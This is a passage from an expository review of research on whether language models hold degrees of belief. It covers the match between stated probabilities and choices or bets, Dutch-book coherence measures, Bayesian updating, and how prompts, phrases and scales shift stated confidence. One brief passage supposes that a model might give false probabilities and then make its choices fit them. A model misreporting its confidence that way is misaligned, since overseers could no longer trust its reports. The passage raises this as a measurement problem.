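
Here *β* is positive and determines how sharply the answers switch from "no" to "yes", while *α* and *β* together determine the threshold at which both are equally likely. Smolin and Wilder fitted these values to most of the cases. For new cases, they estimated *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. If a model's answers came from unrelated habits, no single number could predict them.

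One hidden number per case predicted the strongest models' answers well. When two cases had different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly 80 to 95% of the time, depending on the model and domain, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number for each case or allowing more flexible curves hardly improved the predictions. The method also worked for strong models when the researchers fitted it to two of the three wordings and predicted answers to the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the third. The weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

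The stated probability alone predicted the models' choices almost as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it achieved more than 90% of the improvement over guessing. A single question about probability is therefore a good way to predict such a model's choices, at least in these domains.

The fitted thresholds also show whether the model's probabilities have the right scale. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three wordings. The thresholds for Gemma 3 4B and the mid-sized Qwen3 32B were further from the instructed ones and differed between wordings that should have been equivalent. Weaker models often said yes only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the choice as a bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that a weaker model can still have something like a degree of belief that shapes all its answers, but may not hold it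 as a probability.

These results look more favourable than those of Yamin and colleagues, partly because the two methods treat noise differently. A stated probability that is 10 points too high counts as a discrepancy in the sufficiency test, while the hidden-number method allows for such noise. Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the sufficiency test, using the inferred *z* in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the decision added very little information about the truth. But this version is easier to pass, because the estimate of *z* is already based partly on the decision. Smolin and Wilder also tested newer models. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author, Bryan Wilder.

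Another reason for caution is that the prompts told the models to write out their reasoning before each answer. A model asked whether to screen above 33.3% can write down an estimate of the probability and then compare it with the threshold. If it does this, the agreement shows only that the model arrives at similar estimates in separate conversations and can apply a rule to them, which a clerk could also do with a table of disease rates. The plain decision is more informative in this respect because the prompt gives no threshold, so the model has to weigh the errors itself.

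### How much depends on the reasoning

Written reasoning can also cause mismatches between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about how likely the event was in 30 cases from each domain, without asking for a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences among answers that followed the same piece.

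In another experiment, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. But answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another to some extent, so part of what determines the answers seems to be the same across conversations.

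When a model's stated probability and its choice come from separate pieces of reasoning, a moderate mismatch may mean that the model reached two different conclusions and acted consistently on each. Similarly, a doctor who thinks through the same case twice might give a diagnosis a 50% probability on Monday and 70% on Tuesday. If she then acts on the 70%, she is still acting on her beliefs. To distinguish this from a real gap between reports and choices, an experimenter can have the model reason once, then ask for the probability in one copy of the conversation and the choice in another, so that neither answer influences the other.

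### Declining to answer

A model's confidence should also affect whether it chooses to answer a question. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and required an answer. They then gave the same questions again with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. Its answer-token probabilities from the first round, which the researchers adjusted for overconfidence, were a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than question difficulty was. At an adjusted confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

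To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over declining with its activity on questions where it barely did. They then added this difference to its activity on new questions or subtracted it. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The extra confidence did not come with extra knowledge, since Gemma got 59% of the questions it answered right in the first case and 54% in the second.

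This is part of the evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires, but the researchers may have changed something other than confidence. They found the internal pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma was more or less inclined to decline, so adding the pattern may affect that inclination directly.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect occurred because probability moved away from declining and toward the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most likely option, so it declined exactly when declining had the highest probability. A measure that includes the probability of declining is therefore bound to explain much of the effect.

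In a final experiment, the prompts told the models to decline if their confidence was below a given threshold. Confidence still predicted their choices, but they followed the thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o's adjusted confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at an instructed threshold of only about 46%. With the original wording, Gemma rarely declined unless the threshold was very high, so the researchers had to choose a new wording from 20 alternatives. These models are fairly old. Like the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder, they make choices that depend on confidence but switch at the wrong point.

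### Bets whose size the model chooses

In the experiments so far, the models only had to say yes or no. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, also let models choose how much to bet. Three models predicted, for each of 100 mathematics and logic questions, whether each of six other models would answer correctly. The three predictors started with a million units of a fictional currency called LLMCoin and could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning or losing the amount staked.

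Predictions with larger stakes were more often correct. Of the 871 predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins, 74% were correct, compared with 89% of those with stakes between 10,001 and 40,000. Of the 170 predictions with even larger stakes, all but 2 were correct. Todasco concludes that the stakes show a confidence that yes-or-no predictions alone do not.

Larger stakes would have gone with higher accuracy to some extent even if the models had divided their coins evenly within each round. The models learned the results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Their winnings also accumulated, so they had several times as many coins to bet by the last round.

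The prompt told the models to end with as many coins as possible. To get the highest expected total, a model should stake the maximum of 100,000 on its surest predictions until it runs out of coins, and the minimum on the rest. Instead, the models made thousands of bets of intermediate size, as a cautious gambler would. Todasco never asked them for probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether their stakes matched the probabilities they would have stated.

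In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches before they were played. For each match, each model gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw, and could stake up to $100 of virtual money at the bookmakers' odds. The prompt told the models not to refuse to take part, but they were free to bet nothing. They made 416 forecasts and placed 335 bets. Grok bet on every match, and GPT-5.5 on about half.

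Ding and colleagues measured how closely each model's stakes followed its confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The result was 0.85 for Grok, a little over 0.5 for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and −0.20 for Claude, which tended to stake more when it was less confident. Claude also backed an outcome other than the bookmakers' favourite in 58% of its bets.

Claude's behaviour may not be irrational, because whether a bet is worth taking depends on its price as well as on how likely it is to win. Suppose a model gives the favourite a 60% chance and the underdog 23%. If a winning $1 bet on the favourite earns 50 cents, *r* is 0.5 and the bet is worth taking only if the favourite's chance of winning is above 1/1.5, or 67%. If a winning $1 bet on the underdog earns $4, it is worth taking if the underdog's chance is above 20%. The model should therefore back the underdog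 even though it expects the underdog to lose. On the betting view, what matters is how far the model's probability exceeds the bookmakers'. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that difference, although they followed its confidence closely.

Claude lost 18% of the money it staked and Grok made a profit of 10%. These results are weak evidence about whether the bets matched the models' beliefs, because a bet that matches a mistaken belief also tends to lose money. Each model also gave its probabilities and its bet in the same reply, so even a perfect match would be weaker evidence than a match between probabilities and bets given in separate conversations.

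Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested whether models bet in the direction of their beliefs and found that the models' actions often did not match their confidence. Yamin and colleagues object that this work lacks a formal account of when beliefs and bets should correspond. For example, a risk-averse person with a credence of 0.7 may reasonably refuse a ticket priced at 0.65, but should not bet on the opposite outcome.

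Noise can also reverse the direction of a bet. If the estimates behind a model's answers scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, nearly a third of them will fall below 0.65, and a bet based on one of those will go the other way. A test of direction counts each reversal as a complete failure, however narrow the miss, but noise hardly affects a method that ranks many cases. The age of the models probably matters too, since Smolin and Wilder found that probabilities and choices agree more in more capable models.

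### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The model may have no degree of belief about the event, and may have learned separately how people answer questions about probability and how they respond to bets. In that case, we would not expect any single probability to predict its answers to other questions about the event. The weakest models come closest to this, but even their choices tend to vary with the inferred probability.

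Another possibility is that the model has a credence of 0.6 together with a preference we don't know about. Suppose that losing a point is *k* times as bad for it as winning a point is good. It should then accept the bet only if *cr* is greater than *k*(1 − *c*), which means

*c* > *k* / (*r* + *k*)

With a credence of 0.6, it should refuse the bet if *k* is greater than 3. The same *k* must also account for its other choices:

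| Points won or lost | Threshold if gains and losses count equally | Threshold if losses count three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 1 | 33% | 60% |
| 4 or 1 | 20% | 43% |
| 9 or 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 19 or 1 | 5% | 14% |

If the fitted thresholds for bets follow one such column, a dislike of losses explains them. If no value of *k* fits, the thresholds need a different explanation. Smolin and Wilder mention that a dislike of risk could justify the higher thresholds for bets, but take no position on whether those thresholds are rational.

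The preference might concern what to advise someone else rather than the model's own gains and losses. They asked whether the model "would recommend accepting this bet", and a careful adviser may discourage someone else from gambling even when the odds are good. A smaller model may also fail to work out that a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth accepting only if the probability of winning is above 33%. An experimenter could check this by stating the threshold when describing the bet.

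The third possibility is that the report is too high, perhaps because of later training, and that the rest of the model's behaviour fits a credence of 0.3. Such a model should refuse the bet, and it should also decline to recommend screening when the prompt says to screen above 33.3%. Its thresholds would appear too high by the same amount in all three wordings, so misreporting alone cannot explain the differences between wordings in the weaker models. A reluctance to gamble, by contrast, should raise only the threshold for bets.

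None of these comparisons would expose a model that gave false probabilities and then made every choice to fit them. Researchers would have to look for the hidden credence inside the network, or find circumstances in which the model acted on it. If no such circumstances existed, an interpretationist would have no reason to call the reports false.

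## Whether the stated probabilities agree with one another

Comparing a model's stated probabilities with one another requires no assumption about its preferences, unlike comparing them with its choices. Suppose a chatbot gives a 60% probability that a patient has diabetes in one conversation, and a 50% probability that the same patient does not have it in another. No single degree of belief fits both answers, whatever the chatbot's preferences are.

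### A profit without risk

Suppose an agent's fair prices are 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient has diabetes and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if not. A trader can sell the agent both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the trader hands over $1 and keeps 10 cents. If the prices were 40 and 50 cents, the trader could buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1. A set of bets made at the agent's own prices that is certain to lose the agent money is called a *Dutch book*.

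De Finetti proved that prices for any finite collection of claims allow no Dutch book if and only if they are coherent, which means that some assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes yields all the prices. One half of this is easy to prove. If such an assignment exists, weighting the trader's gains and losses by it gives every bet an average gain of zero. Any combination of bets then also averages zero, so it cannot make a profit in every outcome. The proof of the other half, that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book, uses some geometry.

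One can apply the theorem to a language model by treating its stated probabilities as prices. The model does not have to bet or care about money, because the profit only measures how badly the numbers conflict. This limits what the result means, since the model does not face the certain loss that gives a person a reason to avoid incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its true beliefs.

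Earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether language models are coherent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models on specially designed artificial text and argued that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments were often incoherent and deviated from the laws of probability much as people's do. Paleka and colleagues (2025) then measured incoherence in forecasts by how much a trader could exploit it. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, they checked whether forecasts satisfied particular relations, such as that between a claim and its negation, and found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length.

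### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar wanted a measure that would catch every conflict within a set of forecasts. They showed models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, usually without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. The four ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "the return is in one of the two middle ranges". The researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation. They did this for two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days.

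A program then finds the trader's best Dutch book by choosing how many tickets to buy or sell on each event to maximize the profit in the worst outcome. The prizes on all the tickets together may not exceed $1, because doubling every bet would double the profit. For the diabetes tickets, the trader can sell half of each, receiving 55 cents and paying out 50, for a guaranteed profit of $0.05.

This profit also measures how far the prices are from being coherent. We can make 0.6 and 0.5 coherent by lowering each by 0.05, and no smaller change is enough. In general, let *d* be the smallest number such that moving every price by at most *d* makes the set coherent. If we weight the outcomes by the probabilities in that coherent set, the trader's average gain on a ticket with a prize of *b* is at most *bd*. The prizes add up to at most 1, so the average gain on all the bets is at most *d*. The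 guaranteed profit cannot exceed this average, so it is also at most *d*. A standard theorem from game theory shows that the trader can always achieve *d*.

In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave 0.4000 to the range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above it and 0.8167 to the two ranges together, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on a range pays $1 if the result falls in it, and the model's probabilities set the prices. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each separate range for about 26.1 cents in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for about 27.2 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 1.1 cents. Raising each of the first two answers by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the conflict.

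Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models this way. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A typical set of answers from GPT-OSS-120B was therefore within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, while in a typical set from Mistral at least one answer had to move by about 20 points to make the set coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent even though the 15 included newer and more capable models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Rounding doesn't explain even its small profits, because the models gave four decimal places, which could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

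The models' Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because stock returns are hard to predict. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the models may have learned about these returns in training, since their training data extended beyond the test period. That could improve their Brier scores, but it would not explain any incoherence, because a model that remembered the outcome could give it a probability of 1 and still be coherent.

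### Grouped questions, repeated questions and irrelevant remarks

To find out what affects coherence, Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. Other models may respond differently.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped, but pairing events with a looser logical connection made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models may be able to forecast more coherently if something prompts them to consider related events together.

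The grouped result is weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than it may appear, because a model that sees all 14 questions can estimate the four ranges and get the other answers by adding them up. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) makes this point about models that are shown several candidate answers at once, which can achieve coherence "via simple arithmetic". *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly treats coherence within one conversation as a weaker hypothesis than coherence across separate ones.

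Averaging each answer over up to five runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The model's answers were stable but conflicted with one another.

In another experiment, the prompt contained one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, some about tenfold. One note read, "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Others mentioned having had coffee or being scared about the stock. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the writer claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of about 70%.

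The gut feeling is a questionable test of coherence because the same note accompanied every question. The writer effectively said 70% for an event in one conversation and 70% for its complement in another. A sensible forecaster who gave the writer's opinion a little weight would raise both probabilities, because the two conversations contain different evidence. This explanation does not apply to the phone battery, which is irrelevant to every question. The effect is also small, since a tenfold increase on a profit of 0.002 still means a distance of only about 2 percentage points.

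Relevant information could also make the answers less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company greatly increased incoherence, and naming the company increased it by less. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count these frequencies itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent.

Questions with more logical connections were harder to answer coherently. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding questions about both at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, increased the average profit by 0.0024. To check whether the number of questions explained this, they compared sets of equal size, and the more closely connected sets still produced more incoherence. They also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, and could compute the average profits, 0.007 to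 0.008, without waiting for the outcomes.

### Two routes to the same probability

Potash tested a different law of probability, in which the model has to infer a hidden fact. In one example from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. One source, a newspaper, may be careful or careless, and its record gives some indication of which. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with a probability of 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall probability that the plant closes must be

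0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in *log-odds*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that a change from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

He asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate lasting conflicts from unstable answers. If the gap changed sign between wordings, he attributed it to noise. If it kept the same sign in all three, he counted it towards what he calls the persistent gap.

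| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

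For the two most coherent models, the routes differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large gaps and covers only the reworded questions. DeepSeek, for example, had almost no gap on most questions but a consistently large one on a few. The persistent gaps are uncertain because each model had only 83 reworded comparisons. Potash could distinguish them from zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, and Opus's true persistent gap could be as high as 0.14.

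GLM and Gemini had the same average gap but seem to have different problems. Averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave much of Gemini's.

All the models did well when the task was a short calculation with every number given. The gaps were largest when the prompt described reliability in words such as "usually" and the claim combined several statements. On these questions, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Simpler checks missed the problem, because the probabilities each model gave to the possible hidden facts nearly always added up to about 1. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and each model's answers were no more coherent under the wording that led to more reasoning than under the others.

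In every model, answers with a gap above 0.5 had at least twice the error of answers with a gap below 0.1. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, since two conflicting answers cannot both be right. But the gap does not show which answer is more accurate. The indirect route was closer to the truth in 64% of large-gap cases for Gemini, but in only 28% for Haiku.

### Changing a probability in response to evidence

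Coherence also constrains how probabilities should change. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% probability of having diabetes. A test is positive for 80% of people with diabetes and 10% of people without it. If the test comes back positive, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

Someone who accepts all the numbers on the left but moves to 0.90 has overreacted by their own standards.

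Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for language models to take in evidence. With some, the models changed their probabilities almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. With others, they seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the tasks that required the probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. In the example, if the test is really positive for 30% of healthy people, a doctor who believes the figure is 10% and applies Bayes' theorem correctly will be too confident, and a cautious rule of thumb would offset her error.

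More capable models may be more consistent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* compared pretrained-only models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones were more consistent with the theorem. But a model can get worse during a conversation. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates were approximately Bayesian at first but deteriorated as the interaction went on. *From Drift to Coherence* describes probabilities drifting even when a model answers the same question repeatedly.

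Some apparent failures have other explanations. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions along with various kinds of evidence. Its average confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.94 with good evidence, as it should. Irrelevant text should have made no difference, but confidence fell to 0.71. Accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the text had apparently changed some of the answers. The model may have been less confident partly because it was judging worse answers.

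### Incoherent people and coherent dogmatists

One reason to think an incoherent model lacks credences is that a credence is supposed to be a single state behind many answers. If the answers do not fit together, there may be no such state. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, apply this idea to readings from inside a network. They suggest that if several probes give readings that nearly fit one probability distribution, we might say the model "has beliefs" about the claims. If the readings are far from fitting any distribution, the model may not have beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have missed the right part of the network.

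People are incoherent too. Many judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, which is impossible, yet we don't conclude that they have no degrees of belief. Yamin and colleagues, who tested coherence with a different law of probability, note that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully coherent. If a doctor gives diabetes a probability of 0.6 and its absence 0.5, we can reasonably say her credence in diabetes is around 0.55.

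I think this reply shows that a model could have credences even if its stated probabilities are incoherent, but it gives us no positive reason to think the model has them.

We have much evidence about people's beliefs besides their answers, such as what they want and how they act over many years. A model's answers make up more of the evidence about its beliefs, so disagreement among them matters more.

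The size of the conflict also matters. An error of 0.2 percentage points leaves a model's credence almost as definite as before, but an error of 20 points leaves the model with little definite credence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers asked a mid-sized Qwen model each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and had it state how likely each answer was to be correct. Its probabilities for the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average because the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

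Probabilities may also conflict because of how they are read from the model. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as who is the mayor of the city where a certain author was born. Answering the whole question correctly requires knowing that city's mayor, so confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step alone. The model's sampling frequencies broke this rule for 31% of the questions. Matta and colleagues point out that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the frequencies do not reflect them. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a model that always gives its best guess will have frequencies near 1 even when it is unsure.

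The model's stated probabilities broke the rule for only 4.9% of the questions, but this was because it gave almost everything a probability of nearly 100%. Similarly, Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but nearly always wrong, being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Coherence can also come from a calculation that involves no beliefs. A program that reported the proportion of the past 60 returns in each range would be coherent on all 14 of Andrews and Sarkar's questions. A model can also answer Potash's direct question by working through the possible hidden facts. Both routes then use the same method, so we should expect them to agree. Agreement across separate conversations is stronger evidence of belief when the prompt supplies no numbers and the model has to form its own estimates.

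Finally, a conflict between conversations is a fault only if the same agent answers in both. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each set of questions, because probabilities given in different roles may not need to agree. If every conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein and Lederman propose, even conflicts within one role might be disagreements between agents. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same conflicting answers in run after run, so the conflict depends on the questions and is unlikely to be a chance difference between agents.

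### Whose number is the repaired one?

If we only want better forecasts, we can easily repair incoherence by replacing the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set. For 0.6 and 0.5, the set with the smallest squared distance is 0.55 and 0.45. As in Joyce's argument for coherence, the repaired pair has a lower Brier penalty whether or not the patient has diabetes. Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that generalises this. Every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching measure of distance, and moving to the nearest coherent set by that measure improves the score whatever happens.

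The improvement is guaranteed, but the repaired probability depends on the measure of distance. Suppose a model gives diabetes a probability of 0.99 and its absence 0.5. Squared distance gives a repaired probability of 0.745 for diabetes. The measure that matches the logarithmic rule gives 0.91 because it puts more weight on extreme probabilities. We can't tell from the model's two answers which measure to prefer.

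It is therefore hard to regard the repaired number as the model's own credence without further evidence. A doctor who notices that her probabilities add up to 1.1 can reconsider the case and decide which one was too high, and the result is her opinion because she has accepted it. A program that moves both numbers by the same amount gives the model no chance to reconsider or accept the result. The repaired number can still be a good estimate of the model's credence if the errors in the two answers are about equally large. One way to find out is to check whether 0.745 or 0.91 better predicts the model's treatment advice.

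The alternative is to train the model to be coherent. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. Calculating the penalty requires no knowledge of the outcomes, and it is zero only if the answers to a set of questions are fully coherent. He warns that coherent probabilities can be arbitrary, so the penalty should supplement other training. With no other reward, a model could learn to be a dogmatist. He reports no experiments. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes a training objective based on Dutch books.

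Matta and colleagues say that no one has explored training models against the particular violations they measured, but related methods have had some success. Andrews cites work by Betz and Richardson in which models became more coherent by training on their own output. He also cites Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes. It then did better on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although nobody had trained it to be consistent. This makes sense if the training moved the model's probabilities closer to actual frequencies, because the frequencies in any one group of cases are always coherent.

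Probabilities from a model trained this way are more plausibly its own than probabilities that someone corrected afterwards, because the network itself produces them. But the penalty, like a scoring rule used as a reward, applies only to the reported probabilities, so researchers would still have to check whether the model's choices had changed with them.

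## How prompts, answer formats and sampling change the number

Tests of coherence compare a model's answers to different questions. An experimenter can also ask the same question in different ways. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how likely a patient is to have diabetes, and it answers 70%. In another conversation, she asks for a number from 0 to 20, and it answers 14. The two answers agree, since 14 is 70% of 20. If it had answered 18, the probability would have risen to 90% with no new information about the patient.

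A measurement of a credence should stay the same when only the instrument changes. The instrument includes the wording of the question, the scale, the order of the requests and the method of turning text into a number. The credence itself may change when the prompt adds evidence, such as a blood test result, or when the model reasons about the case first. Some changes to the prompt affect both the instrument and the credence. If the prompt mentions that a colleague suspects diabetes, a somewhat higher probability of diabetes is reasonable, and the experimenter has to decide how large an increase the colleague's opinion can justify.

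If a new wording adds 10 points to every answer, an experimenter can subtract them again, but no such correction will work if the wording changes which patients get the higher probabilities. Researchers often check the order with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

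### One answer in three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang kept the answer fixed and varied how they measured the model's confidence in it. They tested five open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on questions from four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. They prompted each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then computed the probability the model assigned to the words of that guess when they followed different texts. For answers of several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

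In the bare context, the guess followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In another context, "Answer:" came at the start of the model's reply instead of at the end of the user's message. In the original context, the guess followed the full prompt that had produced it.

The average token score was 0.15 in the bare context and 0.73 in the original one, for the same answers. The order of the scores changed too. The ranking score of the token probabilities rose from 0.57 to 0.76, with a rise in all 20 combinations. The stated probabilities, which did not change, had a ranking score of 0.70. So a researcher who used the bare context would usually find that stated probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than token probabilities do, while one who used the original context would tend to find the opposite. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the data clearly favored stated probabilities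 in one context and token probabilities in the other.

Most of the change came from the instructions, and moving the word "Answer:" hardly mattered. Telling the model to give only a short guess, without mentioning probability, removed the advantage of the stated probabilities. Adding the request for a probability shifted the comparison only a little further. This is probably because chatbots tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a reply is unlikely to begin with the one-word answer, however sure the model is that the answer is right.

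These results support Keeling and Street's doubts about treating the probability of a word as a credence, since no credence can be both 0.15 and 0.73. When a model is judging its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability in the prompt that produced the answer, because the ranking is better there. This is sensible advice for catching errors, but a reading can be good at that without being a credence. The same shift appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but was weaker in pretrained-only models. The experiments did not include closed models or reasoning before the answer.

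### Phrases in place of numbers

A doctor is more likely to tell a patient "you probably have diabetes" than "the probability is 0.7". But an experimenter has to translate such phrases into numbers before she can compare them with anything, and she can fix the translation in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues measured verbal confidence this way, offering ten phrases with a range for each, such as "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1. This makes the phrases a coarse numerical scale, on which credences of 0.91 and 0.99 look the same.

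A model could also use phrases in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% sure, a reader who knew this could still recover its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence containing a hedge, they sampled further replies to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these shares over all of a model's sentences with "perhaps" on a dataset to get the confidence the model associates with the word there.

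Within one dataset, this average predicted the confidence behind new uses of the same phrase with an error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. The same phrase also tended to express more confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. The ranking of phrases by confidence looked fairly stable across datasets, partly because sentences without any hedge nearly always ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

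Their benchmark is itself a sampling frequency, which has its own problems, so some of the instability may come from the benchmark rather than the phrases. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, avoided this problem by supplying the probabilities. Their prompts gave nine models 100 probability estimates from a simulated forecasting program and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The forecasts covered subjects as varied as cancer, floods, restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights.

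The models usually chose the same phrase when the prompt was identical, but they often chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability. Changing only the subject could also change the phrase. Stating the most probable value reduced this effect, but the models still put phrases in the wrong order. They therefore had trouble putting a known probability into words, so an odd phrase is poor evidence of an odd credence. The scoring method also penalised models that never used some of the phrases. Most of the models were small, although GPT-5.4 was also tested.

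### Round numbers and unusual scales

When a model states its confidence as a number, it uses few of the available values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78 to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 reported 95 for 42%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

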